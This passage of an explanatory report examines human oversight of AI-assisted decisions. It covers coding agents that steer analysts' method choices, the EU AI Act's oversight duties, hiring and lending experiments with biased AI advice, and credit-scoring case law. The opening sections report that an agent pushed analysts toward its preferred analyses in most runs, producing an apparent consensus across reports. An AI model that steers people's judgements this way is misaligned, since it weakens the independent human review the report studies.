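- exactly nine follow it: 10 × 0.86<sup>9</sup> × 0.14 ≈ 36%

A board that commissioned ten reports as a precaution would now find at least nine in agreement about 58% of the time, and could easily conclude that the question was settled.

The calculation exaggerates the change where a profession already has a favourite method. If 80% of analysts would choose one option anyway, ten of them agree nine to one or better about 38% of the time without an agent. Analysts may also use models from different companies, with different leans. And the agent in the trial was told to take a side, so 86% may be too high for an agent in ordinary use. But with no assigned lean, the agent still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. In a separate post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic warns that AI's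 analytical choices could shape what people collectively understand about the economy and society. Those choices could also shape regulations that agencies draft with AI.

Human experts are not impartial either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research? (2026)* cites a reanalysis of teams that used the same data to estimate how immigration affects support for social policy. In that reanalysis, researchers' own views on immigration were a major reason their estimates differed. When the prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, their estimates barely changed. A model's steady preferences might therefore replace some human prejudice, but they would also remove the disagreement between teams that shows readers how much the results depend on the choice of method.

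### Making the agent's choices visible

An agent makes too many choices to ask the user about each one, so several research groups have tried showing users the important ones. *Agentic Path Maps (2026)* describes a display of the paths an agent could have taken but did not. In a test on data-analysis tasks, the 48 participants rarely considered alternatives unprompted, and they overrelied less when the display showed them some. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave (2026)* presents a tool called Sidecar, which produces "decision cards" while the agent works. A card might show that the agent has picked a particular formula, with a question about whether the user intended it.

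Cards take up the user's attention, and someone must decide which choices deserve one. A card can also steer the user toward the option the agent favors. *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who work with agents, describes one researcher who sometimes got a structured list of options with reasons and reported taking the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time. That is one person's estimate, but it is close to the 86% in the farm trial, where nobody had a list. All the *Atlas* participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, so cards meant to reduce delegation may increase it. Leaving out the recommendation, or at least showing it after the options, seems a sensible precaution.

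Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents either make the best case for every option or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. They did not test either idea. Reading a case for every option takes longer, and it can make a poor option look respectable when one method is better. An agent can still favour one option by giving it the stronger argument.

Asking experts for their view first keeps the agent from supplying one when they have none, but the trial gives some reason to expect only a modest effect. Analysts who had already taken a side kept it about 93% of the time when the agent agreed and gave it up 60% of the time when it disagreed. With the agent's lean set by a coin flip, they would have ended up on its side about 77% of the time, compared with 86% across all choices. The figure could be higher for people who state a view only because the software requires one, since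 they may hold it less firmly than the analysts who volunteered theirs. Asking first would work better if the agent then carried out the expert's choice without arguing, but the expert would lose the benefit of good advice.

A client can remove some of an agent's discretion before it starts work. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents (2026)* reports experiments in which agents analysed the same medical evidence under different framings. When the prompt left the method open, the framing produced an 88-point gap in how often the agents reached a particular conclusion. Specifying the effect to estimate reduced the gap to 72 points, and identifying which measurements came after the exposure reduced it to 54. The farm board could have done something similar by defining productivity. Specifying such details takes a client very little effort, but the remaining gap was large, and clients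 often hire an analyst because they do not know how to define the question.

When the question leaves analytic choices open, an agent can run the alternatives. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, which are tedious for a person but quick for a coding agent. If 15 of the 16 meet the board's threshold, the agent's preference for particular options hardly matters. If eight do, the board learns that it must say what it wants before the data can settle the question. Somebody still has to exclude combinations that make no sense, and the method covers only the choices that somebody thought to list.

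### What a rule could require

A rule requiring a qualified human to approve the analysis would have changed nothing in the trial, because all fifty analysts could have approved it, most of them sincerely. An accuracy standard would not have helped either, because both options were acceptable.

A regulator could target the model's default leans by requiring developers to run their agents repeatedly on tasks with several defensible methods and publish which methods the agents choose. The test that produced the 91% figure is an example, and it needs no human participants. Banning leans would make less sense, since an agent that writes code has to use some measure of productivity. Developers could instead randomise the default. If ten analysts' agents each chose between two measures at random with equal odds, at least nine analysts would use the same measure only about 2% of the time, even if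 they always followed the agent. This would prevent a false consensus across reports, but each report would still rest on an arbitrary choice.

An interface rule could require agents to show consequential choices before a result. It would be hard to draft because which choices are consequential depends on the task. The choice between hectares and costs determines the result in the farm case but would be irrelevant to a hospital. Software makers who fear liability might then show cards for every choice, and users would soon click past them.

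Records of who chose what are easier to specify. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia (2026)* describes a tool for programmers that keeps each design decision in an editable list and links it to the code. A similar list for analysts could record which options the agent proposed, which the analyst examined and who spoke first. This would be far more reliable than asking people afterwards, given that only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent. But it would also let employers monitor their staff closely, and it would not show whether someone who accepted a suggestion quickly had already thought about it at length.

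The most useful requirement may be that reports guiding public decisions state how their conclusions change under the main alternative methods. An auditor can check this by rerunning the analysis, without working out whether the preference for one method came from the analyst or the agent.

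## Recruiters and lenders under the EU's human oversight rule

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including software that ranks job applicants or predicts whether someone will repay a loan. The law relies heavily on a person who can overrule a bad score. The farm analysts chose between methods that were all defensible, but a hiring or lending system can be plainly wrong, for instance by marking applicants down because they are women or foreigners. Two large experiments tested whether the people using such a system correct for that.

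### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, and can specify others for the bank to carry out. A loan officer must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its scores, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool. The officer must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other.

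The Act does not explain how a provider should keep a loan officer aware. It could put a paragraph in the manual, show reminders on the screen or slow the pace of decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will settle for a simple notice. They argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its notice works cannot know whether it meets that requirement.

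The bank's main duty as a deployer, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must also make their staff aware of it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

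None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for hiring and lending on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, evidence on whether such oversight works has to come from research rather than enforcement.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

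The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers needed applicants whose performance they already knew, so they first recruited 528 members of the public. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to return to the lender.

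The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results, as they explain in a shorter paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, which lowered its measured accuracy from about 92% to about 85%.

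Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third worked without AI, and the others saw grades from either the generic or the fair AI, broken down by characteristic. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and lenders earned more if the borrower had returned more points. The researchers told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would not.

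The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Average result of the chosen applicants | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, lenders' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
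| Points repaid, AI's choices | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved, recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved, AI's choices | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

People without AI did no better than chance, and people with AI did no better than those without. Those with AI would have earned more by always accepting its advice, so their main mistake was underreliance, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. The AI's advantage might be smaller with new applicants, since the researchers did not test the software on a separate group. The professionals also got no feedback that could have shown them the advice was good.

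Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the shorter paper, became a bias against women with the generic AI. In the longer report's breakdown, this reversal appears among male professionals, with a weaker effect among female professionals.

The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italian applicants. It gave no grade for nationality, but the screen still showed it, so a German lender could take it into account.

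These results are discouraging for a duty of awareness. The professionals who used the generic AI had read a warning about the specific harm it could cause, yet they followed that AI as often as others followed the fair AI and rated it no less fair. How much they said they relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. The warning may still have had some effect, but the experiment could not test this because no group used the generic AI without a warning.

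The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Warning them about automation bias would not help much if they accept a biased recommendation because they think the company wants it. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

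Interviewees thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. The experiment gave them no chance to show this, because they saw just six characteristics per applicant and the interview score came from a questionnaire. A recruiter who can question a candidate about a gap in employment may notice something the software missed, so the experiment may understate what human reviewers can contribute.

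### Screening résumés with a biased AI

Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 hiring choices by 528 people from a general online sample. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and identify inattentive participants.

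Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw three sets of simulated recommendations: one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias matched the preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate ended up with a majority from one group.

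| AI recommendations | Mostly white choices, high-status jobs | Mostly white choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| White candidates only | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Other candidates only | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants chose mostly white candidates about as often as it recommended them. Wilson, quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), concluded that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But participants resisted even severe bias, the most obvious kind, only slightly. Even people who considered the recommendations poor were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, an AI that recommended only non-white candidates made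 them 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

Participants could have produced these figures while still thinking about each choice. The researchers had designed the four qualified candidates to be about equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the people chosen. Someone who used the recommendations only to break ties would have produced much the same result. Each choice was reasonable on its own, and the discrimination was visible only across many choices. Each participant saw just two sets of biased recommendations, too few to identify a pattern with any confidence.

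The experiment also tested awareness by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This sorting task measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, although no individual comparison was statistically significant. The shift depended on the status of the job but did not detectably depend on the AI's recommendations, so the result does not show that awareness helps people resist a biased AI.

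Several differences could explain why the Americans followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals did. The Americans had a time limit, their pay did not depend on their choices, and most had little hiring experience. Their candidates were also hard to tell apart, whereas the Europeans chose between applicants with visibly different incomes or education. The experiments cannot show which difference mattered most. A warning against relying too much on the AI could have helped the Americans but made the Europeans' results worse, because the Europeans already rejected too much good advice.

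### What a duty of awareness leaves out

Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that, by naming only automation bias, the Act encourages providers to guard against overreliance on AI and neglect underreliance. A software firm that fears a fine could fill the screen with warnings that its scores may be wrong. Loan officers would then overturn more wrong scores but also more right ones, which the joint-accuracy formula shows can easily make decisions worse. Part of the harm would fall on people wrongly refused loans. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers might accept some extra errors to keep people in control, but the Act does not say how many.

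Their larger objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most other causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Article 26(2) does not explicitly cover workload, though courts could read "necessary support" to include enough time.

Enforcement would be difficult even against the right party. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision does not prove automation bias. Recreating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials or check time stamps. If an officer approved 40 recommendations in ten minutes, the time stamps would be good evidence that the officer had not read the files. They would be little help in detecting an officer who spent five minutes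 on each file and still deferred to the score.

Proving bias also requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. An investigator would need about 350 women and 350 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between selection rates of 30% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. A recruiter filling one post is unlikely to see that many candidates, but a large employer or a provider that pools its customers' records might.

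Even a clear statistical gap might not settle whether a recruiter has discriminated unlawfully. The recruiter must follow EU discrimination law rather than the provider's 80% target, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on numerical thresholds. Similarly, compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a lender's decision counts as fully automated under data-protection law, which depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score.

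The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that these standards could require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people use AI, including research on unjustified rejection of its advice. This would be easier than amending the Act and would let the requirements change as the evidence does. But the evidence is unsettled, and a company could cite the European experiment to justify encouraging reliance or the American one to justify discouraging it. The requirement would therefore work better if companies also had to measure how their own staff use AI.

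### How fair software can lead to unfair decisions

Regulators could instead focus on removing bias from the software. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Columbia law professor Talia Gillis explains why this may not be enough. She distinguishes automation, where an organisation acts directly on the algorithm's output, from assistance, where a person considers the output and decides. Laws often require assistance but test the algorithm as if it decided alone. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, but its bias tests cover only the system.

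Gillis warns against what she calls the "input fallacy", the belief that controlling an algorithm's inputs is enough to control discrimination in the result. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, she showed in a formal model that hiding a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase the disparity in final decisions if the person making them is biased.

An algorithm that ignores nationality can lead to unfair decisions when the person using it is biased against foreigners. Suppose two applicants, one local and one foreign, each have an 80% chance of repaying a loan. The loan officer wrongly believes that foreigners are 10 points less likely to repay than their files suggest, and approves anyone above 75%. If the score ignores nationality, the officer sees 80% for both applicants, lowers the foreigner's figure to 70% and refuses the loan. If the score accounts for nationality and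 the officer knows this, the officer has no reason to adjust it and approves both loans.

The example depends on the officer accepting that the score has already taken nationality into account. A more prejudiced officer might lower it anyway. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports only part of the argument. The fair AI failed to remove German professionals' bias against Italians, but it did not make people's choices depend more on their own preferences about gender or nationality. Removing the protected characteristics from the software helped with gender but was not enough for nationality. Regulators would have learned this only by examining the final choices, which is why Gillis wants impact assessments to cover the whole decision-making system.

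### Testing the oversight first

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. A public agency that could not justify letting a faulty algorithm decide who gets a benefit may find it easier to adopt it if an official signs each decision. If the official cannot catch the errors, the signature falsely reassures the public and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame.

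The AI Act exempts some systems from the high-risk duties if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias. Many hiring and credit tools cannot qualify, however, because they profile individuals, and systems that do so always count as high-risk.

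Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Green wrote about governments, and public review would be hard to apply to a private bank choosing software, but a regulator could require the same evidence from the bank or its supplier.

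Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the Act passed, proposes adding randomised trials to this assessment to test whether people can use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. If a system showed biases that human oversight could not prevent, the provider would have to change it before anyone used it.

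For a hiring tool, such a trial could follow the Joint Research Centre's design. The provider would randomly assign recruiters to work without AI, with the normal tool, or with a version altered to favour one group. If recruiters using the altered version chose the favoured group more often, the provider would know that their oversight had not fully corrected the bias. The choices of recruiters working without AI would also show whether recruiters were biased to begin with.

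The obvious objection to testing each oversight arrangement is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a possible "gold standard" but doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist based on current research as a cheaper alternative. A provider could spread the cost of one trial over many customers, but the results might not apply to a customer whose staff have half as much time per case. Recruiters who know they are in a trial may also be more careful than they would be in routine work six months later.

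Monitoring in use would therefore need to follow trials before sale. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It separates real-time oversight, such as a recruiter reviewing one recommendation, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks and can have the system or working arrangements changed. Systemic oversight is better for catching discrimination, since even a careful recruiter cannot see in one application a pattern that emerges over hundreds. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit behind the European experiment, similarly recommends continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

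### Who answers for the decision

Human oversight has sometimes worked, as when child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, which The Parliament Magazine notes. The experts could draw on what they knew of the families' circumstances, while participants in the two hiring experiments had no such knowledge of their candidates. Oversight is most promising where the reviewer has this kind of information and the time to use it. But the same article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

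Another defence of oversight is that it keeps someone answerable to rejected applicants, but the reviewer may be the wrong person to hold responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. A junior loan officer with two minutes per file and a manager who discourages overrides can take the blame for a discriminatory score despite having little power to change it.

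Financial regulators disagree about how much to rely on such reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consider overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Firms had earlier raised related doubts when discussing how AI agents challenge the idea of human review, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026). An agent may take many steps before anyone sees a result, which leaves no obvious point for a person to approve a decision.

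In the same month, the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, was putting more emphasis on human review. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), the agency had been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the work they increasingly hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks.

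A bank can both have loan officers review individual scores and make a senior executive answerable for lending as a whole. Article 26(2) will require EU banks to assign the overseers in any case. The executive can reduce caseloads, change suppliers and compare approval rates across thousands of applicants, and so is better placed than a loan officer to prevent discrimination. But accountability gives the executive little reason to look for a disparity that nobody else can see. Accountability would work better if the regulator also required the bank to measure its final lending decisions and report the results.

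## Laws that apply only when people rely heavily on a score

The AI Act's duties for hiring and lending tools will apply no matter how little a recruiter or loan officer uses the scores. Some other laws apply only when people rely heavily enough on a score. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law and New York City's law on hiring software both work this way, and US law on medical software has a similar test. A company's duties under these laws depend on how people use a score, which is hard for a regulator to find out.

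### When a credit score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in its preamble is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A company that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

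The word "solely" seems to make the law easy to avoid. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee then refuses the loan, the agency can say it only gave advice, and the bank can say a human decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the weighting was a trade secret and that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order anything more. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether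 producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU said it could. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Software alone produced the score, which satisfied the second condition. The lender's reliance on the score mattered only for the third. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, so the score had a significant effect on the applicant.

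The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, so the bank employee's involvement does not affect whether the decision was "solely" automated. A credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 by pointing to a bank employee who signs the refusals if that employee refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

The judges worried about a gap in the law. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

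*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, describes credit scoring as prohibited in principle where clients give the score a "determining role" in granting credit. The ruling did not abolish scoring altogether, and it left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute provided a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

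### What a refusal rate can prove

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. A credit agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while another gives the score little weight. The same score could count as a decision when the agency sends it to the first bank but not when it sends it to the second. The agency may not know how much each bank relies on the score.

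A high refusal rate is also weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them based on income and debts alone, the score added only about five refusals. If they would have refused 40, it added about 55. The bank's records would look the same in both cases. The farm advisory trial could separate agreement from influence because a coin flip determined the agent's recommendations, but credit scores are not assigned at random.

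Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" may still be enough for a court to infer that a bank relies heavily on the score, because few banks would keep paying for a score that added nothing to what they already knew. The inference is weaker when the refusal rate is lower. A bank that refuses 70% of low scorers might rely heavily on the score or hardly use it, and a court would need other evidence to tell which.

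### Explaining the score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what applicants can demand once a score counts as an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more.

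An expert appointed by a second Austrian court thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether hers was accurate.

The CJEU focused on whether the applicant could understand the explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the applicant can tell which of her data it used and how, and providing an algorithm is not enough. It might be more useful to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. If the company thinks an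 explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

This makes the right much more useful to someone whose file contains a mistake. But the applicant would not learn from it how the phone company used the score, or whether anyone there could have approved her despite it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on those facts.

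### A proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, separately from the amendment that has since delayed the AI Act's duties. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that companies may make them if one of the three exceptions applies. Under the contract exception, automating a decision could count as "necessary" even if a human could have made it, for example by assessing a loan application.

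The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and accepted the substance of the second. In March, the digital rights group EDRi noticed that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the new structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even where it is not the only way to decide. A Council draft for a May meeting (Council of the EU, 2026) again begins with the right not to be subject to such a decision.

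White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and that talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament settles its own. Until the two sides agree on a new text, Article 22 still applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

The change to the contract exception could make the threshold less important. A bank that can openly automate its loan decisions has less reason to pay someone to sign each one. It would still have to offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it. That might be more useful than a signature on every file, because the reviewer would hear from an applicant with a specific complaint. It is less clear that credit agencies would benefit, since the applicant's contract is with the bank.

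### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which starts broadly with "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" and similar methods. The law then narrows this to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

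An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias and must notify the public and applicants of its use. Applicants can request an alternative method. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

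The New York threshold, as worded, is easier to meet than Article 22's "solely", because a tool that only assists a recruiter can qualify. But the employer is the first to judge whether its recruiters rely on the tool enough to meet the threshold. A company can instruct recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among many, conclude that the tool does not substantially assist them, and skip both the audit and the notices. Outsiders do not see this reasoning, so they cannot tell whether an employer that has posted no audit has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is breaking the law.

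The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the 32 companies they reviewed, whereas the department had found one.

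Part of the problem was the department's own work. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) lists incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits that employers submitted. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But it had particular trouble with employers that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to a Comptroller's notice reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Better complaint handling will help only a little with these employers, because applicants who do not know that software ranked them are unlikely to complain about it. An inspector who found the software would still have to work out how much the recruiters relied on it.

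### Three recruiters with the same record

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer's software ranks them. The recruiter interviews nine people, all from the top ten. If her choices had nothing to do with the ranking, the odds against this would be more than 100 trillion to one. The employer's records therefore show that her choices matched the software's ranking. This could have happened in at least three ways.

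She might have invited people in the order of the list, skipping one who had withdrawn. She might have read the top ten applications carefully, rejected one for a good reason, and never opened the other 190. Or she might have read all 200 and written down her nine choices before looking at the ranking.

| How she worked | Article 22, going by "solely" | Article 22, after SCHUFA | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
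| Followed the list | Probably applies | Probably applies | Applies, since the list replaced her discretion |
| Read only the top ten | Arguably applies to the 190 she never read | Probably applies to the 190 | Probably applies |
| Chose before seeing the list | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The SCHUFA column is partly guesswork. In that case, an outside agency sent a score to a bank, and the judges worried that an applicant could get an explanation from neither the agency nor the bank. An employer that runs its own ranking software has no outside agency to refer applicants to. Still, the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention alongside automatic loan refusals, so a court could well extend the reasoning to employers.

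The second way of working is probably the most realistic, and it is the hardest case for these laws. The recruiter used real judgement on only ten of the 200 applicants. If an inspector asked whether she had exercised discretion, she could truthfully say yes and describe the candidate she turned down, even though no human had considered the rejected applicant at number 60.

An ordinary hiring file contains the ranking and the list of interviews, which are identical in all three cases. Software might also log which applications the recruiter opened. That would identify a recruiter who read only ten, but not one who read all 200 with the ranking on the screen and still deferred to it. She might not know that she had deferred, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could not reliably report how much they had followed the AI.

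Measuring reliance requires knowing what the recruiter would have done without the list. An employer could find this out, at least on average, by hiding the ranking for a random half of its vacancies. If nine in ten interviews went to the software's top ten when recruiters could see the list, and four in ten when they could not, the list would account for about half of all interviews. A regulator could then decide whether half is "substantial". Asking recruiters to save a shortlist before they see the ranking would be cheaper, but it could change how they work, and they might treat it as a formality if they knew the ranking was coming.

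Under a reliance threshold, few employers will volunteer to measure how much their recruiters depend on the software, because the results may show that the law applies to them. Without those measurements, they can keep saying that their recruiters make the decisions.

### Is a threshold worth having?

The main argument for a threshold is that a law without one can be absurdly broad. The opening words of New York's definition, taken alone, could cover a spreadsheet that averages interview marks. An employer would then need an independent bias audit for a calculation that any recruiter could do by hand. A small firm might drop a harmless tool to avoid paying for audits and notices. A score also does applicants little harm if nobody pays attention to it.

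A threshold can encourage real review too, if it depends on what people actually do. After SCHUFA, a bank employee who approves every refusal does not take the score outside Article 22, but one who regularly reaches a different conclusion might. Under a test that required only that a human be involved, the two employees would count equally.

The argument against these laws is that companies can meet the test for human involvement without improving their decisions. Ji (2026) writes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes that person's attention and confidence. Ji also objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the operator and neglects the person the decision affects. The applicant at number 60, whose application nobody read, is a good example of such a person.

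A company might even make worse decisions to look independent of its software. Suppose a lender's software is right about 90% of applications, and the lender tells staff to overturn 10% of its recommendations so that nobody can accuse them of just following it. If staff pick those cases at random, they correct 10 errors and introduce 90 new ones in every 1,000 applications. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, but the lender now has a better argument that its staff exercise discretion.

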